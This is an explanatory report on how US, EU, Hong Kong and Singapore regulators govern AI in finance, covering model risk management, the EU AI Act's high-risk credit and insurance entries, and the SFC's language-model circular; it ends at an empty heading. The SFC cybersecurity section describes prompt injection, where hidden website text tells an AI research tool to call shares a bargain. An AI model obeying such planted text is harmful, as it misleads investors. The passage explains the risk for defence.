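# How financial regulators around the world converge and diverge on AI rules

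## Who regulates AI in finance, and with what kinds of rule?

Financial regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, binding rules and published expectations that govern how banks, insurers, brokers and fund managers use AI systems. Some are new, such as the European Union's AI Act, a general law that covers a few financial uses like consumer credit scoring, and the AI texts written by the financial authorities of Hong Kong and Singapore. Many are older. An American broker that uses a language model, for example, is mainly subject to conduct rules that predate the technology. A bank that runs one credit model in Frankfurt, Singapore and New York therefore deals with several supervisors, who may ask for different things or for the same things in different words.

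### The regulators

Securities regulators police markets and the firms that deal with investors. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) licenses brokers, advisers and fund managers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes rules under federal statutes and brings cases against firms that break them. In the EU, national regulators supervise most firms. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issues guidance to keep national supervision consistent, and directly supervises only a few kinds of firm, such as credit rating agencies.

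The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that most US brokerage firms dealing with the public must join. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them, all under the SEC's oversight. Singapore instead concentrates nearly all financial regulation in the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, which also supervises banks, insurers, securities firms and payment companies. A single MAS document can therefore apply to the whole sector.

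Prudential supervisors check that banks and insurers are sound, with the capital to absorb losses and the controls to avoid them. In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share the federal supervision of state-chartered ones. Britain has the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England. The EU has one authority for banking and another for insurance and pensions, alongside ESMA, and the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest euro-area banks.

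These different jobs affect what each regulator writes about AI. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences" from models, and gives financial loss, errors in financial statements and bad management decisions as examples. The agencies are concerned with the bank's own health. A securities regulator looking at the same software would start with the client who received bad advice. Differences between an SFC text and a Federal Reserve text may therefore come from the regulators' mandates rather than from different approaches to AI in Hong Kong and the United States.

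### From statute to information paper

Statutes such as Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance and Singapore's Banking Act have the greatest legal force, as does the EU's AI Act. A firm that breaks these laws risks fines, the loss of its licence and, for some offences, prosecution. Binding rules that regulators make under statutory powers rank next. The SEC and FINRA call theirs rules. MAS issues some of its binding requirements as "Notices", each addressed to a class of firms, and breaching one can be a criminal offence.

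Some regulatory texts fall between law and purely voluntary guidance, because they lack legal force but firms can still face consequences for ignoring them. In Hong Kong, section 169 of the Ordinance lets the SFC publish codes of conduct for the firms it licenses, and a breach may lead to disciplinary action, according to the SFC's *Codes and guidelines*. Section 399 gives the SFC a wider power to issue codes and guidelines on anything within its functions. These are not legislation, and a firm is not liable to proceedings solely for departing from one.

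The SFC puts pressure on firms through licensing. A licensed firm must remain "fit and proper", a legal test that includes honesty, competence and financial soundness, and the SFC judges whether it does. The SFC's *Guidelines on Competence*, for example, do not have the force of law, and a breach alone gives the SFC no case. But the breach may count against a person's fitness when the SFC decides whether they can stay in business.

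Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) do not bind firms, but how well a firm observes them may affect MAS's overall risk assessment of it, as Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction* explains. Supervisors generally watch riskier firms more closely. Breaching a Singapore code can lead to a private reprimand or public censure. A 2016 Asian Development Bank guide to Singapore's bond market put MAS guidelines on the lowest of four tiers, alongside practice notes and circulars. That ranking fairly reflects their legal force, but a firm that ignored them could still get into trouble.

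Circulars are letters from regulators to firms. In Singapore they have no legal effect. In Hong Kong, the SFC uses some circulars to describe how it will exercise its powers and others to give interpretations of the statute that it presents as definitive. But only a court can settle what the statute means. The Hong Kong law firm Timothy Loh has pointed out that if the SFC says a business needs no licence and a court later disagrees, the business has broken the law even though it followed the SFC's view.

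Instruments with the same name can have different force in different countries, and "notice" is the most misleading name. A MAS Notice is binding, while FINRA uses its Regulatory Notices both to announce rule changes and to remind members how existing rules apply to something new, and the reminders add no duties. Below these are information papers, in which a supervisor reports what it saw on its inspections and which practices it thought good. A firm that disregards one breaks no rule, though it may hear the same points at its next examination. Industry handbooks carry even less weight. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that MAS published one on AI risk in March 2026, developed by a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital-market firms and others.

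"Guidance" is nearly as ambiguous. Regulators often use the word for a supervisory expectation, a published view of good conduct that examiners keep in mind. The US bank agencies gave their April 2026 text less weight than that. They wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", which, read literally, lets a bank disregard the whole document. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says more narrowly that non-compliance "alone" brings no criticism. A footnote in the joint text supports this narrower reading, because in it the agencies keep the right to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. So a bank may depart from the guidance, but not recklessly, and it is hard to predict from the text where examiners will draw that line.

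### Rules that take no notice of the tool

Much of the binding law that governs AI in finance does not mention AI. Lawyers call such rules technology-neutral because they apply to an activity whatever tool the firm uses. For example, a rule that a broker must have reasonable grounds for recommending a share applies whether the idea came from an analyst, a spreadsheet or a language model. If the model invents an earnings figure and the broker gives it to a client without checking it, the broker remains responsible and cannot transfer that responsibility to the software supplier.

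Applying existing duties to AI appeals to regulators because it leaves no gap when a new tool arrives, but it doesn't tell firms how to comply. A duty to supervise staff, for example, assumes that staff can explain their decisions and learn from warnings, so it is not obvious what the duty requires for a system that drafts thousands of client messages a day. Regulators tend to respond with guidelines, circulars and notices on how the old duty applies to the new tool, which is one reason so many AI texts in finance sit in the lower half of the ladder.

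Rules for a particular tool give firms more detail, but regulators have to keep them up to date. The OCC issued examination guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and withdrew it only in April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026), when the agencies replaced several older documents with one text on models in general.

### The model risk cycle

Banks used statistical models to lend, price and set aside capital long before chatbots became a concern, and supervisors developed a routine for controlling those models. This routine, called model risk management, consists of listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models a firm relies on. Most later texts on AI in finance are written for readers who already know this practice. US agencies set it out in guidance in 2011, and the April 2026 text that replaced that guidance illustrates the steps well enough.

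Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. The bank first records the model in an inventory, with enough information for someone to understand its risks and the combined risks of all the bank's models. The combined risks are easy to overlook, because models that each look sound can fail together if they share a bad data source. The bank also rates how material the model is, based on how much business depends on its output (exposure) and what the bank uses that output for (purpose). If the model is immaterial, the bank may do little more than keep it in the inventory and watch for changes in its use.

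Validation comes next, generally before first use. Experts with enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to force changes, examine whether the design makes sense and whether the predictions are accurate. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies call this "effective challenge". For the default model, the experts question the choice of data and assumptions, then compare predicted defaults with actual ones, including defaults from a period the developers did not use to build it. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, but it should then limit the use or watch the results more closely.

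Then someone with authority approves the model for a stated purpose. Approval for car loans does not carry over to mortgages, and the agencies advise fresh analysis before a bank uses a model beyond its original purpose. The bank monitors the model for as long as it is in use, because applicants and economic conditions change. When performance worsens beyond the bank's own thresholds, staff may recalibrate the model, manually correct its output, or rebuild it, and a rebuilt model goes back to validation.

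A bank that buys its model from a vendor has the same work to do with less information, since the vendor may not disclose the code, data or method. The agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design and track its results.

Language models are harder to fit into the cycle than models whose vendors keep their workings secret. A bank can eventually check a default model's predictions against whether borrowers repay, but no later event shows whether a language model summarised a research report correctly. The agencies also define a "model" in terms of "quantitative estimates", which is an awkward fit for a system that produces prose. The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, as "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models, including machine-learned credit scores.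 The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

### What firms use AI for

Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), which the ECB published in November. Good figures for finance alone are scarce. About 20% of all EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, roughly 6.5 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures cited in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The share in finance is probably higher. In US surveys, AI use is higher in finance, information technology and professional services than in manufacturing, but the surveys differ in their definitions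 and respondents, so the American results cannot be compared directly with the European one.

Regulators worry about some uses of AI in finance more than others. A fraud filter that blocks a genuine payment is a nuisance, while a bad credit score can deprive someone of a home. The EU's AI Act classes consumer credit scoring as high-risk, but not fraud detection.

Shared suppliers raise a different worry. In the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, listed "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among the factors that increase operational risk. Weistroffer found that firms can share a risk through common technology even when they use it for different tasks. Model risk management is poorly suited to catching this because it works firm by firm, so each bank can keep a perfect inventory without anyone noticing that they all use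 the same supplier.

### Four measures of likeness

Rules converge when they become more alike over time and diverge when they become less so. They can be alike in wording, substance, legal force or enforcement. Wording is the terms and definitions a text uses. Substance is what a firm has to do, such as which systems to list, what to test and whom to tell. Legal force is how binding the text is and the consequences that follow from that. Enforcement is what the regulator does in practice, through inspections, penalties and published cases. It is the hardest of the four to observe, because a private reprimand or a change in MAS's risk assessment of a bank leaves little public trace.

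A rule's legal force can change while its substance stays much the same. In August 2019 MAS put key requirements from its existing guidelines on technology risk into a binding Notice on Cyber Hygiene, which took effect a year later, as Rahmat Lim's *MAS issues new legally binding requirements to raise cybersecurity standards* (2019) reported.

The US guidance of April 2026 and the AI guidelines that MAS issued on 7 October are both non-binding, and their vocabulary overlaps. MAS wants firms to manage risk across the AI life cycle and to cover AI from third parties, in proportion to the risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). MAS's consultation draft also included inventories and an assessment of materiality, as Plenitude Consulting's *MAS Publishes Consultation Paper on AI Risk Management* (2025) noted, and American bankers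 would recognise both.

The MAS guidelines are broader in scope than the US guidance, applying to every financial institution and to all forms of AI, including generative systems and agents. A bank with offices in both countries could reuse much of its paperwork for a credit model, then find that only the Singapore guidelines cover its customer-service chatbot. The 2011 US guidance had no such exclusion, so the two jurisdictions moved apart on this point during 2026. Non-compliance also has greater consequences in Singapore, where MAS can count it against the bank in its risk assessment, while the US agencies have said they will not criticize a bank for non-compliance alone. Enforcement cannot be compared yet because, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the MAS provisions on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on life cycle controls a year later.

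## What does the EU AI Act ask of financial firms, and how do EU regulators apply it?

The European Union's AI rules are in a statute, which gives them more legal force than the American or Singaporean guidelines, but most of the duties apply to only a few of the ways financial firms use AI. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems and sets few for the rest. A bank that scores mortgage applicants with AI will have to document, test, register and monitor the system, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach. A fund manager that uses AI to pick shares has almost no duties under the Act.

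When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it drew partly on the EU's experience with product safety law, as Almada (2024) recounts in *The EU AI Act*. The Act therefore treats an AI system as a product that someone puts on the market. The "provider" develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it to use under its own name. The "deployer" uses it professionally. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

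### Which financial systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Two entries concern finance directly. Point 5(b) covers systems meant to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

The detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. According to *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final text by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with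 authority, but supervisors will probably start from the guidelines.

The Commission's draft limits the credit entry to services that people need for ordinary life. These include loans, mortgages, credit card limits and bank accounts, as well as housing, electricity and telephone contracts where the landlord or supplier relies on a score. Buying securities, borrowing on margin, premium credit cards and holiday loans fall outside the entry. To stay outside it, a lender has to show that its system serves only non-essential products, because a single essential use brings the system under the entry.

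Systems used for lending to companies are also outside the high-risk category. A self-employed person is a natural person, but in one of the Commission's examples, a system that scores an unincorporated business from business data alone is not high-risk. A system that checks the finances of an owner who backs a company's loan is not high-risk either, because the company is the main beneficiary. Two people with equally precarious incomes could therefore get different protection from the same bank.

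A system that only sets the interest rate falls outside the credit entry, even if it uses a credit score as an input, while a system that scores and prices in one process falls inside. This leaves a gap, because a very high rate can amount to a refusal. The Commission makes the gap harder to exploit by treating linked systems as one when their combined output materially influences an individual decision. It's not obvious how a supervisor would apply that rule to a scoring model that feeds a separate pricing tool.

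The fraud exception applies to systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud, such as spotting forged payslips. Such a system stays outside the entry even if a lender later uses its output in a credit assessment. Anti-money-laundering tools do not qualify for the exception, but this matters only if the bank also uses them to judge creditworthiness.

Part of the draft concerns bank capital models. With a supervisor's permission, a bank may calculate its capital requirements from its own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default, a method called the internal ratings-based approach. EU capital law's "use test" then requires the bank to use the same ratings in its everyday lending and risk management. A recital in the AI Act, an explanatory passage before the binding articles, exempts models that calculate capital from the high-risk category. But using such a model in lending, as the use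 test requires, can make it high-risk.

Under the Commission's approach, a system's classification depends on all its purposes. A model that only calculates risk-weighted exposures is not high-risk, but it is if the bank also uses it to assess applicants, whatever its main purpose. If a bank runs two systems and one feeds the other, only the one that scores applicants is high-risk. Supervisors and providers have to decide case by case whether a bank has one system or two, so the classification may depend heavily on how the bank's engineers have arranged the software.

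For insurance, the Commission reads "risk assessment and pricing" in point 5(c) to cover a system that does either. The point applies to private long-term care cover, life cover sold with a loan, and personal pensions that matter to someone's livelihood in old age. It does not apply to motor or home insurance. It also excludes insurance-based investment products, which may be hard to maintain because some people use them to save for retirement. Claims handling is excluded too, although the Commission acknowledges that it may affect how people benefit from their cover. Point 5(c) has no fraud exception, so adding a fraud-detection feature to a pricing system does not change its classification.

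An AI system stays on the high-risk list even if a person makes the final decision. *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, sets out the Act's exemptions. A listed system is exempt if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already completed, detects deviations from earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. These exemptions do not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate them. Credit scoring does that almost by definition, so lenders will rarely qualify.

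According to Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services*, whether a lender's scoring formula counts as AI depends on the facts, and the answer remains uncertain where a firm combines statistical techniques with automated inference or decision-making. The law firm reports that this uncertainty forces institutions to make conservative assumptions. For example, a bank may treat a twenty-year-old statistical scorecard as high-risk to be safe.

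### What providers and deployers must do, inside the EU and outside it

The provider has the heavier obligations. Before the system goes into use, the provider must meet the technical requirements described below, assess the system's compliance itself, sign a declaration of compliance and register the system in an EU database. Credit and insurance systems do not need outside certification. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor its performance and report serious incidents.

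Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must also tell applicants when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them. Applicants significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

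A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. For example, a bank that adapts a general chatbot to assess loan applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer must normally cooperate by supplying documentation, information on known failures and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Developers of general chatbots have an incentive to include this restriction in their terms, which would leave the bank to prove compliance for a model whose inner workings it cannot examine.

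The Act also applies to firms outside the EU. It covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, deployers located in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere whose system's output is used in the EU (AGORA, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024). So if a bank in New York uses software in America to score a resident of Lyon for a loan, the system falls under the Act. Passador and Bravi (2025) examine what this means for US institutions in Europe, alongside the ECB's prudential supervision.

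### How far existing financial rules count

EU banks and insurers already follow detailed rules on governance, models and records. To avoid duplicating this work, the Act gives them "limited derogations", described in Recital 158. These vary by requirement.

| Requirement | What the firm must do | Do existing financial rules count? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | The firm may combine this with its existing risk procedures |
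| Data (Art. 10) | Use relevant, representative data; look for bias and correct it | No specific relief |
| Technical documentation (Arts. 11, 18) | Describe the system before use; keep the file for ten years | The firm keeps it with the records financial law requires |
| Logs (Arts. 12, 19, 26) | Record events automatically; keep the logs for at least six months | As for documentation |
| Information for deployers (Art. 13) | Supply instructions, including the system's limits | No specific relief |
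| Human oversight (Arts. 14, 26) | Let a competent person understand, question and override the output | No specific relief |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Perform consistently and resist errors and attacks | No specific relief |
| Quality management (Art. 17) | Keep written policies on design, testing, data and accountability | Yes, through internal governance rules, with three exceptions |
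| Post-market monitoring (Art. 72) | Collect and analyse performance data after launch | The firm may build it into existing systems if protection is equivalent |
| Incident reports (Art. 73) | Report serious incidents to the authority | Yes in part, where the firm has equivalent reporting duties |
| Deployer's monitoring (Art. 26) | Watch the system in use and alert the provider to risks | Yes, through internal governance rules |
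| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Art. 27) | Assess the effect on people before first use | The firm may reuse parts of its data protection assessment |

The AI Act gives financial firms the broadest relief on quality management. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 17* page, treats a financial institution as meeting that duty if it complies with the governance rules in EU financial law. This relief excludes risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting, arguably the parts that matter most to the people the system judges. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles, shows that a bank may do post-market monitoring through its existing systems, but only if they protect people equally well.

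Firms may combine the AI Act's procedures with their existing ones, but the existing ones may not be enough, because "risk" means different things in the AI Act and in financial law. Suppose a default model like the one in the previous section predicts well overall but leads the bank to reject reliable borrowers from one ethnic group. The bank loses little, so a prudential review might pass the model. Under the AI Act, however, this is a risk to fundamental rights, which the provider must look for and reduce.

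Detecting bias takes data that banks often don't hold, such as applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law generally forbids them to process it. The Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The firm must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the data, share it with nobody and delete it once the bias is corrected. Since July 2026, deployers as well as providers may use this exception.

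Apart from the narrowed incident reporting and the reuse of a data protection assessment, this relief is only for institutions that EU financial law already regulates. A software company that sells credit scores to banks cannot rely on financial governance rules, so it must build the whole quality management system itself. The same requirement can therefore cost the company much more than it costs the banks.

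Deployers of credit and insurance systems also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Most private companies don't have this duty, which otherwise falls mainly on public bodies and private firms that provide public services. The lender or insurer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the firm will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It then notifies the authority of the results. Since the 2026 amendments, a firm can cross-refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it, and the Commission's AI Office has to produce a questionnaire to simplify the task.

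### The postponement to December 2027

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance more expensive than planned. Competitiveness was also a motive.

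The duties will apply to a credit or insurance system launched before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers deployers, so a lender using an exempt system does not have to carry out the impact assessment for it. For products sold in many copies, the first unit's launch date applies to all units of the same type and model.

How much this exempts depends on what firms and supervisors count as a significant change, since banks recalibrate or rebuild their credit models from time to time. The Commission's draft suggests using the definition of a material model change from the existing rules on internal ratings. A model would then probably stay exempt after a routine adjustment but lose the exemption after a rebuild. This gives a bank some reason to launch its new scoring system by November 2027 and then avoid redesigning it for as long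 as it can. The incentive to avoid redesign is the worse of the two, because an outdated model can harm borrowers as well as the bank.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Its bans on certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Firms must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though the Omnibus softened this duty by no longer requiring a particular level of knowledge. Since August 2026, new customer-service chatbots have had to make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The rules for general-purpose models mainly bind the models' developers.

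### Several authorities for one firm

The Act leaves most supervision of financial AI to the authorities that already supervise the firms. National financial supervisors oversee high-risk systems directly connected with a financial service, although a member state may choose another body if it ensures coordination. The European Commission's *Article 74* page gives the current wording. If a bank is part of the euro area's common supervisory system, the national authority should also report to the ECB, without delay, anything that might matter for prudential supervision.

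A euro-area bank that buys a credit-scoring product can still come under several authorities. The national supervisor checks that the bank uses the product as the Act requires. The ECB, if it supervises the bank directly, examines whether the model could cause lending losses. The data protection authority has its own powers over the applicants' data, and an equality body can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. If the vendor built the product on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office alone supervises the vendor under the Act, while the national supervisor continues to supervise the bank. The Omnibus excludes systems that financial institutions themselves provide from the AI Office's supervision, but this simplifies supervision only for banks that build their own systems.

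The European Banking Authority (EBA) compared the Act's requirements with EU banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions. It published its conclusions in a factsheet on 21 November 2025, which Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* summarises. Four days later the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in finance which, like the factsheet, called for proportionate implementation without unnecessary burden.

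Hogan Lovells accepts the EBA's finding but objects that the Act and prudential rules still don't integrate seamlessly. A bank can comply with both at once, but complying with one doesn't satisfy the other. The Act's text supports this objection, since it gives financial firms no specific relief on data, human oversight or accuracy, which are central to a scoring model. The finding still matters to banks because it means that complying with the Act should not force them to break a prudential rule. It provides little information about compliance costs and doesn't cover insurers or investment firms.

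In the Omnibus, the legislators went further for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. They gave the Commission power to limit particular requirements where EU product law already protects people equally well. That power does not extend to credit scoring or insurance, where firms have only the derogations of 2024. The difference is arguably reasonable, since product safety law and the AI Act both aim to protect the person who uses the product, while much banking law protects the bank. Nobody will know how heavy the overlap is in practice until supervisors begin to apply the duties in December 2027.

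### Insurance outside the high-risk list

The AI Act's high-risk duties cover AI that insurers use to price life and health policies, but not AI they may use to price car insurance, settle claims, detect fraud or answer customers. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) addressed these other uses in a 2025 opinion on AI governance and risk management. An impact assessment for the opinion is dated 10 February 2025 (European Parliament, 2025).

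EIOPA addressed the opinion to national supervisors and based it on existing insurance law, such as the rules on governance and on treating customers fairly. It added no new legal duties. The opinion covers data governance, fairness, record-keeping, explainability, human oversight and cybersecurity, most of which also appear in the table above, and EIOPA expects insurers to act in proportion to the risk. EU insurers thus face similar demands for a motor pricing model and a life pricing model, but those for the motor model come from a supervisor's reading of general rules, while those for the life model are specific duties with specific fines.

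### Securities markets and MiFID II

The high-risk list in Annex III barely affects brokers, advisers and fund managers, because it has no entry for investment advice, portfolio management or trading. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, which collects the examples from the draft guidelines, puts two borderline cases outside the credit entry. The first is a system that assesses whether a product is suitable for a customer, provided the result plays no part in judging creditworthiness. The second is a system that decides how much a client may borrow against their securities. An automated adviser is therefore not a high-risk system, even if it puts a pensioner's savings into unsuitable funds.

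A securities firm's most likely high-risk system is recruitment software, because recruitment is on the Annex III list. A broker that uses AI to screen job applicants will have the full set of high-risk duties for that software, but none of them for the software that advises its clients.

MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services, protects clients and is mostly technology-neutral. It requires firms to act in the client's best interest, recommend only suitable investments, keep records, and have adequate systems and controls. On 30 May 2024 ESMA published a statement on how these duties apply when firms use AI in retail investment services. The firm's management body remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA also warned about opaque systems, poor data and staff who rely too heavily on AI output. The statement also covers tools such as ChatGPT that employees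 use without their managers' approval. Like the EIOPA opinion, it created no new duties.

Trading is the exception to that neutrality, because MiFID II has specific rules for trading algorithms, whether or not they use AI. A firm that trades by algorithm must notify its supervisor, test its systems, block erroneous orders before they reach the market, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. EU legislators wrote these rules with conventional programs in mind, and a model that changes its behaviour as it learns is harder to test before use. ESMA issued a briefing on algorithmic trading in February 2026 and has made AI a supervisory priority for 2027. For securities firms, EU oversight of AI depends more on how national supervisors interpret MiFID II than on the AI Act.

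## What do Hong Kong and Singapore expect of firms?

Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, said in a circular of 12 November 2024 that giving investment advice is one of the riskiest things a firm can do with a language model. The EU's list of high-risk AI uses does not include investment advice. Singapore's MAS covers every kind of AI in every financial institution in its Guidelines of October 2026, which followed a set of principles from 2018. Neither the circular nor the Guidelines are legally binding, but both regulators can take a firm's failure to follow them into account when they assess it.

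### The SFC's circular on language models

The SFC addressed its circular to "licensed corporations", companies that hold its licence for regulated activities such as dealing in securities or advising on them. Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing AI-Related Cybersecurity Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024) lists asset managers, hedge funds and private equity firms as typical examples. According to A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*, the circular applies to a firm that offers clients a service powered by a generative language model or uses a third-party product containing one, as long as the use relates to its regulated activities. It applies whether the firm built the model, bought it or downloaded it for free.

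The circular therefore does not cover a broker's use of a chatbot to write job advertisements. It also does not cover a fund manager's machine-learning model that forecasts share prices from past prices, because the model does not generate language, although the manager's ordinary conduct duties still apply. By contrast, the guidance that American bank supervisors issued in April 2026 covers numerical models and excludes generative AI. A financial group with a bank in New York and a broker in Hong Kong could have almost no AI systems covered by both texts.

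MinterEllison's *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI* recounts that when the SFC wrote the circular, it already knew of firms using language models to answer clients' questions, summarise information, write research reports, look for investment signals and generate computer code. The SFC worried most that these models can produce fluent but false answers, known as hallucinations. They can also give different answers to the same question, reproduce biases in their training data and leak confidential information, and users tend to trust them too much. An appendix lists these and other risks.

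The circular took effect on the day the SFC issued it, though the SFC acknowledged that firms would need time to update their policies and promised to be pragmatic in the meantime. Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) describes it as guidance on how firms can meet their regulatory obligations when they use language models. Those obligations come mostly from the SFC's code of conduct, which requires a firm to act with due skill, care and diligence and to make sure its recommendations suit the client. The second part of Debevoise's commentary, *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024), instead refers to "new requirements". Both descriptions are fair. The SFC cannot discipline a firm merely for departing from the circular, but a firm that ignored it would struggle to show due care, because the SFC had already told it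 what care involves.

### Four core principles

The SFC arranged its expectations under four core principles and told firms to apply them in proportion to the risk of each use.

Senior managers must stay closely involved throughout the life of an AI system and make sure that qualified people oversee the work, whether the firm develops a model or buys one (Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI*). A licensed firm may rely on its parent company's AI specialists, but its own management remains responsible. Local managers at the Hong Kong arm of a foreign bank therefore need to know enough about a model to answer the SFC's questions, even if someone in London or New York chose it.

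The SFC's principle on model risk resembles existing practice in banks. A firm that develops or customises a model should validate it before use, keep the validators separate from the developers where practicable, test it again after any material change, and monitor it afterwards. Customising includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on the firm's own data. The SFC wants firms to test the whole system, from the user's question to the final answer, because an error can come from any part of it. For example, an AI research assistant with an excellent model can still give a wrong answer if its search tool retrieves last year's accounts.

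Good results in this kind of testing don't guarantee that the next answer will be correct, which is presumably why the SFC relies on people to check the output in the riskiest uses.

Under its principle on cybersecurity and data, the SFC expects firms to keep up with new kinds of attack and, where practicable, periodically attack their own systems to find weaknesses. One unusual weakness of language models is that they can treat text they read as an instruction. For example, someone could hide a sentence on a company's website telling any AI that reads the page to describe the shares as a bargain, and a broker's research tool might do so. The SFC also expects firms to encrypt confidential data, check the quality of the data they use for customisation, and comply with Hong Kong's privacy law.

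The last principle is that a firm should choose outside providers carefully, assess how well they manage their own model risks, agree who is responsible for which security measures, and plan for service failures. This is reasonable advice for a large bank, but a fund manager with ten employees has little chance of getting a major AI developer to answer a questionnaire, and will probably have to rely on whatever the developer publishes. The EU faces the same imbalance but has a law that places duties on developers directly. The SFC has no authority over an AI company that does no securities business, so it can only act through the firms that buy the company's services.

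### Advice, recommendations and research

The SFC treats using a language model to provide investment recommendations, advice or research to clients as a high-risk use case, because inaccurate output could lead a firm to recommend an unsuitable product. It expects firms to take four extra measures in these cases.

- The firm validates and monitors the model specifically for factual accuracy, to a level that suits the use.
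- A person reviews the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client.
- The firm tests whether the answers hold up when users phrase the same question differently.
- The firm tells clients that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be wrong, and keeps telling them instead of relying on a single notice.

The human review requirement has the greatest practical effect. It adds little work for a research department, where an analyst who drafts a report with a language model would normally read it before publication. It is a serious obstacle for a chatbot that tells clients which funds to buy, because the main reasons to have one are that it is instant and cheap, and it is neither if an employee has to check every answer. The SFC hasn't banned automated advice from language models, but a firm that follows the circular can hardly offer it to the public at scale. Older robo-advisers,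 which allocate a client's money by fixed formulas, fall under the SFC's earlier guidelines on online platforms and don't need an employee to approve each recommendation.

Human reviewers can miss errors, because someone who approves two hundred correct answers in a morning may not read the next one closely, and a hallucinated figure looks just like a real one. Review works best when the reviewer has the source documents and enough time to check them. The SFC asks firms to use competent reviewers but lets each firm decide how much work to give them.

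The boundary of the category is also not always clear. A chatbot that explains a fund's fees is probably giving information, but if it adds in the same conversation that the fees are low for the client's age group, it is probably giving advice. Firms will have to decide what their systems may discuss, and some will find it simpler to block any question that could lead to a recommendation.

Hong Kong's licensing rules already required licensed firms to notify the SFC of significant changes in their business or services, generally within seven business days. The circular reminds firms that adopting a language model may count as such a change. The SFC also encourages firms planning a high-risk use to talk to it earlier, preferably while they are still designing the product. These talks are voluntary and are not an approval process. Sensible firms will probably take part, since changing a design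 is much cheaper than withdrawing a service from clients.

Debevoise suspected that the circular would influence other financial regulators because its advice was so clear and practical. The Singapore Guidelines, which came two years later, also cover senior management, testing and outside providers, but MAS left each institution to judge which uses are high-risk instead of naming particular ones as the SFC did.

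### Hong Kong's banks and the government's policy

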